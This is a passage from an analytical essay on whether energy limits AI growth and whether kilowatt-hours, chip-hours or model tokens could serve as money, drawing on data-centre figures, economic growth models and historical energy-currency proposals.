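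More efficient chips offset part of the growth in demand for power. Since 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This implies that compute per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 43% a year. However, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the total compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improves at the same rate everywhere, each quarter's new chips need about 75% more power than those sold a year earlier. Turbine and transformer factories aren't expanding nearly that fast.

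### Power at a particular place and hour

Data centres often lack power only at the busiest hours of the year. Ostrovsky reports that if they could cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, or about 22 hours' worth, by partly shutting down at peak times, the American grid would have 76 GW of spare capacity. Outside those peaks, there are already enough power stations. The technocrats made a similar argument about idle generators in 1934, and it is stronger for a customer that can pause its work when demand is high. But pausing isn't easy, and Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing it if it were.

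Timing also matters on much shorter scales. According to the IEA, the load of an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. In *The rise of the power economy*, Bugi infers that the economics of kilowatts is replacing that of kilowatt-hours, so customers will value control over power rather than a stock of energy. Bugi runs a battery company and has an interest in this conclusion, but the swings are a real engineering problem. The IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

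Power can also be short in particular places. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which by the estimates in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* is about a quarter of Japan's power, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Even in a country with enough power overall, a company has to find a site where the grid can deliver it. Some American developers have responded by planning their own gas-fired power stations. They had proposed 70 GW of these when the IEA reported, but only 5.6 GW was under construction. A data centre that relies on its own generators needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings.

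When installed chips sit idle for lack of power, electricity can be worth far more than its usual price, as a rough calculation shows. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the computing equipment for a 1 GW campus costs about $28 billion. At Epoch AI's rate of 24% a year, leaving it idle for a year wastes $6.7 billion. The campus would have used 6.2 billion kWh in that time, so its owner loses about $1.08 for every kWh not delivered, 13 times the normal price. At a site with empty racks, a kWh is worth almost nothing extra. Electricity can therefore be a small part of the cost and still be the binding input at a particular site.

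### Horinger, where energy is plentiful and chips are not

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the opposite problem. China has abundant electricity, but American export controls keep its companies from buying the best chips or much of the equipment for making them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the site's computing capacity. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and worked out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the buildings could use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside.

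An estimated 113,000 Huawei chips were running at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

Horinger also uses about 2.7 times as much electricity as Nvidia GB300 racks would for the same computation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Horinger's computing equipment has a power capacity of 170 MW, which gives about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, and draws about 142 kW, which gives nearly 1,270 per megawatt.

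According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's 2025 CloudMatrix 384 system outperformed Nvidia's rack of the time by joining many more chips together, but it drew 559 kW against 145 kW and used about 2.3 times as much energy per computation. An accountant who priced computation by its energy content would call this wasteful, but Huawei has a good reason to accept it. SemiAnalysis argues that such a design makes sense for a country with plenty of power, and notes that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has. The kitchens in the economy of robots and meals accepted a similar inefficiency when chips became scarce.

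Horinger may even have spare power. The cooling equipment on its four completed AI buildings could support 286 MW of computers, but Epoch AI expects the buildings to use only about 216 MW once all four are running, because customers reportedly occupy about 76% of the racks in the area. A shortage of chips could explain the empty racks, but so could weak demand.

Chips themselves have bottlenecks that change over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times by 2028. Huawei's main problem should then start to shift from memory to the performance of each chip. Electricity remains plentiful throughout. Horinger is only one site, so it can't establish what limits AI in China as a whole, and the chip shortage is partly the result of American law, which could change. But Horinger is still a counterexample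 to the idea that abundant energy is enough to produce abundant compute.

### Growth when machines can do all the work

Shortages of chips and turbines could matter much less if machines could make both. Economists have begun to model economies in which AI can do all or nearly all work. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) starts from the assumption that enough compute can do any job that people do. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which growth cannot continue without, from supplementary work, which it can. Producing energy would be an example of bottleneck work, while some of the arts and hospitality may be supplementary. As compute grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. In the long run, total output approaches:

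Y = A × (C + H)

Here C is the available compute, H is the compute needed to replace the people still working, and A is output per unit of compute. If the population is stable, H stays about the same. Once C is a thousand times larger than H, doubling compute almost doubles output, while doubling the workforce raises it by 0.1%.

Compute is the binding input in Restrepo's model, because machines can do all the bottleneck work and human services therefore don't hold back growth. The basic model has no land, minerals or separate supply of energy, and the growth of compute is an assumption, so the model can support a claim about energy only with an extra step. Compute equals the power supplied to chips multiplied by the operations they perform per joule, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of the growth rates of power and efficiency. If chips are easy to make and can't become any more efficient,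 output can grow only as fast as the power supply.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh mainly model an economy that can keep accumulating machines, where human services limit growth only while some tasks remain too complex to automate. They also consider irreproducible factors, which are inputs that nobody can produce and would include land and minerals. These can slow growth even after machines have taken over all human tasks, and can reduce wages further. The argument applies to any essential input that machines can't make more of, and doesn't single out energy.

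In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), people are the main limit on growth. Their model doesn't allow land or minerals to be the limiting factor. Tasks depend on one another, so slow progress in the tasks that people still do holds back everything else. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. This result depends heavily on a few human tasks remaining necessary, so readers who expect AI to take over nearly all work within a few years will find it far too cautious.

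A simple formula illustrates what happens when inputs can't easily replace one another. Suppose energy is 7% of the cost of compute, as in Epoch AI's data centre, and output depends on energy E and all other inputs M as follows:

output = 1 / (0.07/E + 0.93/M)

Both E and M start at 1, so output does too. If machines multiply M without limit while E stays the same, output can't exceed 1/0.07, or about 14. When output has risen sevenfold, energy accounts for half of all costs. Energy could therefore eventually limit output even though its share of costs is small today. But the same formula applies if the 7% is land or human care, and whichever input grows most slowly sets the ceiling.

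### Would energy be the slowest to grow?

The best argument that energy would be the binding input is that physics limits how efficient chips can become. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than the best chips of that time. If efficiency improved by 43% a year, chips would reach that limit in about 15 years. Other kinds of computer might exceed it, but nobody yet makes them at scale.

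Physical work also takes energy, and better software can reduce that need only so much. Bugi cites 0.5 to 3.75 kW for a humanoid robot. A billion of them working around the clock would use 4,400 to 33,000 TWh a year, which is between about a seventh of the world's present electricity use and slightly more than all of it. If those robots can build more robots, energy demand could grow very quickly.

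There is also a limit on how much heat the earth can get rid of without warming. Machines can build chips and recycle metals, but they cannot remove this limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If the world used nearly 80 times as much energy as it does now, and none of it came from sunlight, the heat would warm the surface about as strongly as greenhouse gases and other human influences on the climate do today. Energy use growing 30% a year would reach that level in 17 years. Solar power adds much less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but it needs land.

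Machines able to make chips abundant could also make solar panels and transformers abundant, so anyone who expects energy to remain scarce needs to explain why machines would solve one shortage and not the other. Physical limits would explain it, but only after energy use has grown enormously. Until then, a lack of permits, suitable sites or refined minerals may delay a new power station for longer than any shortage of energy.

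Efficiency can also improve without better chips. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, much faster than the hardware has improved, although people have also found more demanding uses for AI. Suppose a day of office work takes an AI ten million tokens, mostly text it has already processed, at about 100 Wh per million. The day's work then uses 1 kWh, about a third of the energy in a worker's daily food. At that rate, a year of such work for each of the world's 3.6 billion workers would take about 900 TWh, slightly less than the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. Harder work could easily take ten times as many tokens, and the estimate leaves out physical work. Still, energy looks like a much weaker limit on mental work than on physical work.

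The IEA also expects economic growth driven by AI to raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, largely because the growth would be concentrated in services that use little energy. That forecast doesn't cover an economy of self-replicating robots, so it weakens the case for an energy limit in the 2030s more than the case for one later.

History gives some reason to expect the bottleneck to keep moving. In *Energy Access is the New Source of AI Advantage*, Tang and Zhao write that profits went first to companies that controlled network connections, then to those that helped people find things online, then to those with compute. They think power is next. In each case, they argue, high profits attracted investment until the scarce thing became easy to buy. They use this pattern to explain why companies should secure power now. But if the pattern continues, power will become easy to buy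 too, and something else will be scarce.

### How near each period comes to a single binding input

Judging by current costs, energy is far from being AI's only scarce input. Over the next several years, many American sites could well lack only power, while Chinese sites have power but lack chips. A planner responsible for sites in both countries would need separate prices for power and chips.

Prices would come closest to tracking energy content in an economy of self-replicating machines, but probably only late in its development, when chips and solar panels were plentiful and limits on sunlight or heat were slowing growth. During the rapid growth before that, high interest rates would keep prices from tracking energy content, because the owner of a machine that can copy itself in a year would want nearly two machines back after lending it for a year. Once growth slowed and interest rates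 fell, energy content could become a good guide to the prices of many manufactured goods, though it would remain a poor guide to the price of a house by the sea or an evening with a particular musician.

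## What happens when money is defined in or backed by electricity

A country could make the kilowatt-hour its unit of money even if energy content is a poor guide to prices. Unlike the technocrats' certificate, this money would circulate. People could save it, lend it and owe it for years. Most of the problems with electricity money involve debts.

### Three ways to tie money to electricity

The simplest design changes only a legal definition. The law lets anyone who owes one unit settle the debt by delivering one kWh at a named point on the grid, or something of the same market value. Banks keep accounts in these units, and people pay one another by transfer. Hardly anyone would ask for the electricity, but the right to ask for it would keep the unit's value close to the market price of a kWh, because traders could profit from any gap between the two until it closed. Hall (1982), in *Explorations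 in the Gold Standard and Related Policies for Stabilizing the Dollar*, analysed commodity standards of this kind and argued that the government should hold no stock of the commodity. A government with a stock could sell it to hold down the commodity's price while other prices rose, as the United States did with gold until 1968.

A redeemable note is a promise by its issuer. For example, a power company might sell notes for cash, each redeemable for one kWh on demand, and the notes could then circulate as money. When a holder returns a note, the company credits the holder's meter and cancels the note. If notes became cheaper than electricity, customers would buy them to pay their power bills, which would push the price back up. The company's generating capacity backs the notes, but it holds no stock of electricity. If it had a one-gigawatt station and 8.76 billion notes outstanding, it would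 need a full year at maximum output to redeem them all.

The Brazilian physicist Tiago Fernandes would apply a similar idea to a whole country. Fernandes (2017), in *Some Physics Notions on Monetary Standard*, ties the amount of money to the energy that the country's power sources can supply:

M = c₁E₁ + c₂E₂ + …

Here E₁ is the average amount of electricity that one source, such as hydropower, can supply, and c₁ is the money issued for each unit of that electricity. Suppose a country issues one unit of money per kWh and can supply 300 billion kWh a year from dams and 100 billion from solar panels. If drought cuts the dams' output to 250 billion kWh, the country has to withdraw an eighth of its money unless other sources make up the loss. Fernandes expects critics to say that governments would build useless power stations in order to print money. He replies that a glut would make electricity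 cheap and further stations unattractive, and that power stations take years or decades to plan and build. The point about building times no longer holds for solar farms, which builders can now finish in months. His formula also fixes only the quantity of money, so a unit would be worth one kWh only if holders could exchange it for that much electricity.

In the third design, the issuer charges a battery or pumps water uphill, creates one token for each kWh stored, and releases the energy when a holder returns the token.

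A token can also track the price of electricity without being backed by electricity. *SoK* (2025), a survey of stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value against something else), separates the asset that sets a token's target value from the asset that backs it. *LED*, a proposal for an "energy-based cash system", would track the price of energy but use volatile cryptocurrencies as collateral, so its holders would bear the risk of a crash in the collateral as well as changes in energy prices. Some energy tokens have no target value. The Romanian company Restart Energy sold its MWAT token for $0.10, and each holder could trade up to a megawatt-hour a month on its platform. By December 2021 the token traded at around $0.01, according to *Blockchain-enabled tokenization for sustainable and inclusive infrastructure investment* (2022). The token only gave holders access to a marketplace,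 so the price of electricity didn't set a minimum price for it.

### How the price of electricity sets every other price

If a basket of groceries costs €60 and a kWh costs €0.10, the basket costs 600 kWh. In general:

price of goods in kWh = price of goods in euros ÷ price of electricity in euros

The euros cancel, so the general price level is the inverse of electricity's price relative to other goods. If electricity doubles in price relative to everything else, all other prices must halve.

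Prices measured in kWh could swing sharply, as Germany's recent energy crisis shows. Wholesale electricity there averaged about 3 cents per kWh in 2020 and 23.5 cents in 2022, after Russia cut its gas deliveries. Consumer prices rose by about 10% in euros over the same two years, but would have fallen by 86% if measured in kWh.

A wage of €3,000 a month in 2020 was worth 98,500 kWh. If the contract fixed the wage in kWh, the employer would owe the equivalent of €23,200 a month in 2022. About 14,000 kWh would then buy the same goods as before, so employers and workers would need to agree on an 86% pay cut within two years, and shops would have to cut their prices just as fast. If they don't, according to Hall, sellers who keep their old prices are in effect asking for more than before, so goods go unsold, and output and employment fall until sellers lower their prices.

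Debts are harder to adjust, because the lender has a contract. Suppose someone borrowed €100,000 in 2020, or 3.28 million kWh, to be repaid without interest in ten yearly instalments of 328,000 kWh:

| Year | Wholesale price (cents per kWh) | Consumer prices in kWh (2020 = 100) | Instalment in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.05 | 100 | |
| 2021 | 9.7 | 32 | 31,800 |
| 2022 | 23.5 | 14 | 77,300 |
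| 2023 | 9.5 | 37 | 31,200 |
| 2024 | 7.9 | 46 | 25,800 |

After four instalments the borrower has paid €166,000 on a loan of €100,000 and still owes six more. Few households or firms could afford these payments, so the borrower would probably go bankrupt before the lender collected a windfall.

The pandemic made electricity unusually cheap in 2020, but if the loan had started in 2019, the 2022 instalment would still have been about €62,500. A better objection is that prices would have behaved differently if Germany had really used such money. Hall makes the same point about gold, since an American gold standard might have steadied the gold market. A deep recession would have reduced demand for power and lowered the peak price, but it would not have restored the gas supply.

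Gold was no steadier in Hall's time. Its purchasing power rose by 350% between 1970 and 1974, fell by 32% over the next two years, then rose by 600% to a peak in 1980. Hall concluded that a fixed gold standard would have brought "crushing deflation" while gold was rising. German wholesale electricity gained about as much purchasing power in two years as gold did in the four years to 1980.

### When electricity becomes cheaper

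Under the price-level formula, prices in kWh rise whenever electricity gets cheaper relative to other things. This contradicts the claim in Electrek's opinion piece *Electricity is about to become the new base currency* that the kilowatt-hour would bring "No politics. No inflation. Just physics." American households paid about 5.6 cents per kWh in 1932, when the technocrats became famous, and about 2.1 cents in 1970, while consumer prices nearly tripled. Prices in kWh would have risen about 7.5-fold, or more than 5% a year for 38 years. At that rate, a lender repaid the same number of kWh after ten years could buy about 40% less with them.

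Steady inflation does less harm than a sudden spike, because lenders who expect it can charge more interest. *LED* also argues that people find new uses for energy as it gets cheaper, which slows the fall in its price. This is true up to a point, but the relative price of electricity in the United States fell by almost nine-tenths between 1932 and 1970, even though Americans came to use far more of it to run refrigerators, air conditioners and televisions.

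Electricity money would have done much better over the last fifty years. American households paid about 3.5 cents per kWh in 1975 and 16.5 cents in 2024, while consumer prices rose nearly sixfold in dollars. Prices in kWh would have risen by only about a quarter. But a household tariff mostly pays for wires and power stations, and regulators approve it. If that tariff defined money, a regulator who allowed a 10% increase would raise the real value of every debt in the country. Politics also affects power prices in Electrek's own examples from China, where the government charges some industries more and offers to cut bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

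An AI economy could push prices in energy money either way. If AI improves power station construction faster than other production, electricity gets cheaper relative to other goods and electricity money inflates. The case for counting in energy is strongest if energy becomes the main limit on production, but energy money would then deflate persistently. Prices would follow the energy needed to make goods, so they would fall as fast as production became more efficient. If the energy needed to make an average good fell by 10% a year, someone who borrowed the price of 100 meals would have to repay the price of 287 meals ten years later.

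### One kilowatt-hour is many goods

The value of a kWh depends on when and where it is delivered, far more than the value of an ounce of gold does. During a winter storm in February 2021, wholesale power in Texas sold for $9 per kWh for several days, though it normally costs a few cents. In Germany, the wholesale price was below zero in 457 hours of 2024, mostly when solar and wind output exceeded demand. Generators paid customers to take the surplus because shutting down would have cost more, or because they earned a subsidy for each kWh.

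A note redeemable for "one kilowatt-hour" needs a rule for who chooses the hour of delivery. An issuer with that choice will deliver the electricity on a sunny Sunday in May, when its price may be negative. If holders choose, they will all redeem their notes on the coldest evening of the winter, when power stations are already running at full capacity.

The value of a kWh also depends on where it is delivered. Chinese customers pay about 8.4 US cents per kWh on average, according to Electrek, and German households pay several times as much. *RSDM* (Lin and Lin, 2026) proposes a world currency that AI agents could use. Lin and Lin like the idea of money measured in kWh because the unit refers to something useful, but they reject it in practice because a holder in one country couldn't redeem a token issued in another. They suggest that a middle-class household should be able to keep a year's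 income at home in whatever backs its money. At the Chinese price, $50,000 would buy about 595,000 kWh, enough to fill some 44,000 home batteries, while the same sum in gold would fit in a coat pocket.

Storage is the worst problem for tokens backed by stored energy. *The black hole of logistics costs of digitizing commodity money* (2021) argues that a fully backed token with a fixed face value can't last, because the issuer's storage costs keep growing while the promise stays the same. *A parallel monetary system based on the redeemable self-decaying money* (2025) states this as a theorem and compares such a token to a perpetual motion machine. The theorem assumes that the issuer has no other income. An issuer could charge for transactions, or lend out the collateral and cover its costs with the interest, though the collateral would then no longer be in storage. Lin and Lin propose a token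 whose claim shrinks over time to pay for its own storage.

This works for metal. With storage fees of 0.5% a year, a one-gram silver token would still be redeemable for about 0.95 grams after ten years. It doesn't work for electricity, because storage costs far more than the electricity is worth. A grid battery costs very roughly $120 for each kWh of capacity and lasts perhaps 15 years, so storing one kWh costs about $8 a year. Since a kWh is worth 8.4 cents, storage fees would use up a one-kWh token in less than four days. Storing energy as pumped water is cheaper, and storing it as coal is much cheaper still, but the holder of a coal-backed token owns coal, whose price often moves differently from the price of electricity.

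### What a contract or an index can repair

A delivery contract can specify when and where the electricity is supplied. Hall points out that gold's transport costs are negligible, but that most other commodities would need a standard delivery point, as they already have on commodity exchanges. For electricity, the unit could be one kilowatt supplied through every hour of a year at a named grid hub, with the parties settling in cash. Power exchanges trade contracts much like this. These contracts average out the negative prices on Sundays and the high prices on winter evenings. They don't remove a swing like that of 2022, which appears in the table even though the German figures are already yearly averages. The price of a contract for power spread over the next decade would have moved less, since traders expected the crisis to pass.

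An index goes further, with the authorities adding kWh to the unit when prices are above target and removing some when they are below. In 1920 the American economist Irving Fisher proposed doing this with gold, changing the dollar's gold content each month so that it always bought the same basket of goods. Fisher would have corrected the whole error every month, but Hall thought that too aggressive and suggested correcting a twelfth of it, so that if prices stayed 1% too high for a year, the adjustments would add up to 1%.

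Neither speed suits electricity very well. Suppose electricity's relative price suddenly rises sevenfold, and other prices respond at once. Under Hall's rule, prices would still be almost 70% below target a year later. Fisher's rule would return them to target in about five months, but only by drastically changing the money's definition each time. Hall doubted that even monthly redefinition could keep up with the gold market.

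An index works well for ordinary fluctuations. Bordo and Dittmar (2003) found that Fisher's scheme would reduce uncertainty about inflation roughly tenfold compared with a gold standard. But the stability comes from the basket of goods. Someone who signs a ten-year lease in indexed kWh is in effect promising a fixed quantity of groceries, clothes and rent. The authorities could define the unit in copper or ordinary banknotes instead and index it to the same basket.

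### Ford, Edison and Fuller

Few of the people who proposed electricity money dealt with these problems. Henry Ford told the *New York Tribune* in December 1921 that the standard "would be a certain amount of energy exerted for one hour" and equal to one dollar. *100 Years Ago, Henry Ford Proposed 'Energy Currency' To Replace Gold* (Bourgi, 2021) also quotes him as saying that the details "will be worked out when Congress cares to hear about it". Bitcoin, which Bourgi thinks has vindicated Ford, rewards people for using electricity but gives its holders no claim to any. Ford's main aim was to take control of money away from those who owned gold. The Spectator (1923) passed on a report that he wanted to replace gold because he insisted that Jewish bankers controlled it, a conspiracy theory his newspaper had been spreading for years.

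Thomas Edison mostly supported a way of paying for the Muscle Shoals dam that didn't require anyone to count in kilowatt-hours. He wanted the government to print $30 million in notes instead of borrowing the money by selling bonds, because with bonds taxpayers would eventually pay $66 million, including interest. "If our nation can issue a dollar bond, it can issue a dollar bill," he said in an interview transcribed by the blog The Economic Realms. Edison was right that bonds and notes rest on the same public credit. But a bondholder agrees to wait, while people who receive new notes can spend them immediately, which raises prices if the economy is already busy. The economy wasn't busy in 1921, and $30 million was a small sum, so the plan would probably have done little harm.

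The next year, Edison designed his own currency and chose to back it with crops. The economist David Hammes describes the plan in Shine's *Thomas Edison's quixotic plan for monetary policy*. A farmer would deliver wheat to a government warehouse and receive new money worth half the wheat's average price over the past 25 years, plus certificates of ownership, which the farmer could sell or use to reclaim the wheat within a year. Thirty-six commodities besides gold would have backed the currency. Edison sent a long questionnaire to 17 economists and businessmen, and those who answered at length mostly found the scheme costly, inflationary and open to political manipulation. Senator George Norris blocked Ford's bid for the dam, as Miles recounts in the magazine *Garden & Gun*, and later helped create the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that sold the power for dollars.

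Buckminster Fuller (1895-1983), the American designer who popularized the geodesic dome, had an answer to the problem that electricity's price depends on where it is. In *Critical Path* (1981) he proposed linking the power grids of all the continents, so that stations idle at night could supply countries where it was day, and stating costs everywhere in kWh. A world grid would narrow the price differences between hours and regions, though they would reappear whenever a line reached capacity. Fuller was less careful about value. He often cited a calculation that a gallon of petroleum would cost more than a million dollars if the heat and pressure that made it were billed at household electricity rates. But the price of petroleum depends on what drivers will pay and what well owners will accept, and both are far below that figure.

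### A token that moves energy as data

In 2022, Maxwell Murialdo and Jonathan Belof, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, proposed a token that anyone could create by putting in one kWh of electricity, plus a fee, and destroy to get one kWh back, with no company in between. They argued that electricity is useful everywhere and that its price had been relatively stable for fifty years, according to The Block's *DOE-backed researchers propose a solution to a stablecoin paradox* (2022).

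Their scheme depends on a device that the physicist Leo Szilard imagined in 1929. A single gas molecule bounces around in a box. Someone finds out which half it is in, slides a partition into the middle, and lets the molecule push the partition outward. The push does useful work, using energy the molecule takes from the heat of its surroundings. This doesn't break the second law of thermodynamics, because the machine has recorded one bit of information (left or right), and erasing that record takes at least as much energy as the push supplied. *The Hot Bit I* (2013) explains that one bit can yield at most kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant.

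Industrial News' *Energy transmission on the blockchain conceptualised* describes how one person, Bob, could transfer useful energy to another, Alice, without a power line. Alice runs Szilard engines on heat from the ground, which generates electricity but fills her drives with useless records. She sends the records to Bob, who uses electricity to erase them. Bob loses about as much useful energy as Alice gains.

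The physics is sound, but the scheme requires an impractical amount of data. At 20°C a bit yields about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one kWh takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ bits. A connection carrying a trillion bits a second would take about 40 million years to send them. Alice can't compress the data, because the molecule's positions are random. Better engines wouldn't help, because these figures already assume the theoretical maximum energy per bit. Murialdo told The Block that existing Szilard engines were "just research devices", and nobody has built the network. He also expected traders to exploit differences in electricity prices between places until there was close to a single world price. A power line would serve those traders better, since a kWh sent as data would take millions of years to arrive.

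### Would a basket of commodities do better?

Hall looked for a unit whose price had moved with the cost of living. From 14 candidates he picked ammonium nitrate (a fertiliser), copper, aluminium and plywood, and named the unit ANCAP after them. At 1967 prices, a unit contained 33 cents' worth of fertiliser, 12 of copper, 36 of aluminium and 19 of plywood. In its worst years between the war and 1980, its price moved about ten percentage points more or less than the cost of living, which made it far steadier than gold or wholesale electricity. But Hall chose the four goods after seeing how their prices had behaved, which partly explains the good fit. Fertiliser and aluminium also take a lot of energy to make, and European prices for both soared in the 2021-22 energy crisis.

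Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian free-market economist, had supported a broader version in 1943. The authorities would set a price for a basket of raw materials, buy when the market fell below it and sell when the market rose above it. *Hayek's Dream Meets Distributed Ledgers*, by Ambrosino, Fantacci and Sember, traces the appeal of this plan to how people behave in uncertain times, when everyone tries to hold safe assets. Under a gold standard, this diverts effort into mining a metal with few other uses and drives down all other prices. If money is backed by raw materials, the same demand keeps farms and mines working, and society comes out of the slump with large stocks of useful goods.

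Electricity can't back a currency the way a storable commodity can. Factories need less power in a slump, but a central bank that bought the surplus would have nowhere to store it. Nicholas Kaldor and two other economists, who revived the idea of a currency backed by stored commodities in 1964, wanted standardised commodities that keep reasonably well and are hard to manipulate, so they left out petroleum. Venezuela launched the petro, a state cryptocurrency tied to oil, in 2018 and dropped it in January 2024 after very little use.

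Milton Friedman opposed the plans of Hayek's day in *Commodity-Reserve Currency* (1951). In a passage that *The Gold Standard* quotes, he wrote that the "fundamental defect" of a commodity standard is that adding to the stock of money uses up real resources. This objection is overwhelming for electricity stored in batteries, because backing $1 trillion of money at the Chinese electricity price would take nearly 12 trillion kWh, more than a third of the electricity the world generates in a year, and the batteries would cost about twelve times the world's annual economic output.

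Friedman's objection doesn't apply to a unit that the law only defines in kWh, because nobody has to store anything. Such a unit should be compared with well-managed ordinary money. Hall thought his four-commodity standard would have worked better than actual American policy after 1965, but he didn't think it clearly better than well-run paper money. A central bank that could adjust the electricity content of a dollar every month by a fixed rule could instead adjust the supply of dollars by the same rule, and then a cold winter or a closed pipeline would no longer change what everybody owes.

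## Energy, computing time and model tokens as units for AI economies

A new unit of account could emerge without a law or a central bank behind it if firms and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for someone, including buying things) started quoting prices to one another in kilowatt-hours, hours of chip time or model tokens. Elon Musk is the best-known person to predict something like this, though his remarks mix several claims.

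### What Musk and Altman have said

In November 2025, on a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, Elon Musk said that money would eventually disappear as a concept. He called energy "the true currency" because no government can create it by passing a law. His claim is mainly a forecast that energy will remain scarce after AI and robots have made most other things plentiful.

Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026) reported his June 2026 post that mass and energy could eventually replace dollars, in a future where AI harnessed a millionth of the Sun's power. That is about 20 million times the power the world uses now and about 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the earth, so most of the collectors would have to be in space. A forecast about an economy of that size is weak evidence about how firms will quote prices in 2030.

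Musk's timetable became much shorter in July, when he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that money might no longer matter in 2036, as 席 recounts in *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟* (2026). This forecast of abundance doesn't by itself require an energy unit. Lichtenberg reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026) that the investor Vinod Khosla agreed "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

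Musk came closest to proposing a monetary unit in an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, he said that money would gradually lose its role as a measure of value, and that systems would settle with one another in physical quantities such as watts, tonnage, mass and energy. He has also said that AI will care about "wattage and tonnage".

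A price list needs a single unit, so using both watts and tonnes would require an exchange rate between them, such as the number of kilowatt-hours a tonne of copper is worth. A useful rate would have to come from a market, because the conversion physics offers, E = mc², makes a kilogram of anything equal to 25 billion kWh and would therefore value a kilogram of gravel the same as a kilogram of chips.

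Musk still counts in dollars. In the same interview, he estimated that purely digital AI could add about $30 trillion a year to world output. כלאב (2026), in *רובוטים וכלכלת העתיד*, an analysis for the Israeli newspaper Globes, points out that he was also launching a money-transfer app. The app could earn a good return in the ten years he expects money to last, so launching it doesn't quite contradict his prediction, but it does suggest that he isn't planning around an energy unit yet.

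In October, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagreed with Musk's claim that money would lose its importance. He was sure that money would still matter in ten years, and named concentrated power and wealth among his main worries about AI, according to Lenta.ru's *С Маском не согласились по поводу потери деньгами значимости* (2026), citing the American outlet TMZ. He did not say whether energy would be scarce.

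Altman's forecast for energy is almost the opposite of Musk's. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects both intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He also expects that once machines build data centres, the cost of intelligence should approach the cost of electricity. That would require cheap chips and low interest rates, and today electricity is only a small part of the cost. In 2024 Altman had called compute the currency of the future, but he went on to describe it as a precious commodity, so this too was a forecast of scarcity, not a proposal to price everyday goods in computing time.

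### How companies bill for AI now

AI companies bill in ordinary money. Consumers mostly pay a monthly subscription, and developers pay a dollar price per million tokens. The price usually depends on the type of token. Compared with new input, text that the model writes costs perhaps five to eight times as much, and input that the model has already processed and stored costs around a tenth as much. Like the kilowatt-hour on an electricity bill, the token measures how much the customer used, and the company multiplies the number of tokens by a price in dollars.

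Some sellers charge for results instead. The software company Intercom has charged 99 cents for each customer query that its AI agent resolves. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said in July 2026 that companies' trouble with token bills would be gone within a year, because they would pay for business outcomes and other firms would manage the tokens for them. 许 reports in *AI将转向“按结果付费”？* that rising token costs had already led several companies to cut their AI budgets.

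OpenAI tried to move in this direction. It planned to charge a single price per task, instead of charging by the token, for its next generation of models, but customers objected strongly. Altman described the attempt in October to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in an interview that Cheeky Pint published as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), which has a chapter titled "Token pricing is fake". According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), customers preferred to pay by the token, even if padded answers made that more expensive, because they didn't want a price they couldn't check.

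Customers' preference for tokens is understandable, because they can compare the token counts of two similar jobs and ask why one used twice as many. But they wanted tokens only as a measure of usage, and were content to be billed in dollars.

### Four units compared

A good unit of account is the same for everyone, and both sides of a deal can check it. Its value should change slowly enough for people to sign contracts in it. It also helps if both parties already earn or spend in that unit, because neither has to worry about the exchange rate.

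| Unit | Is each one the same? | Can both parties check it? | How does its value move? | Who can use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilowatt-hour | Only at the same place and hour | Yes, with a meter | Can rise or fall several-fold in two years | Anyone connected to the grid |
| Chip-hour | Only for the same chip and a similar site | Mostly, by running tests | Falls as better chips arrive, rises in shortages | Mainly AI developers |
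| Model token | Only within one model, and not always then | The count partly, the quality hardly | At a fixed quality, has fallen very fast | Customers of that model |
| Dollar | Yes | Yes | Usually loses a few percent a year | Almost anyone |

Of the three, the model token is the worst unit of account. Each developer cuts text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph may be 100 tokens for one company's model and 120 for another's. Some companies charge for a model's reasoning without showing all of it, so the buyer has to trust the seller's count. A model with cheap tokens may also use more of them for the same task. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its low-priced Kimi K3, Taylor said nobody yet knew whether it was cheaper to use.

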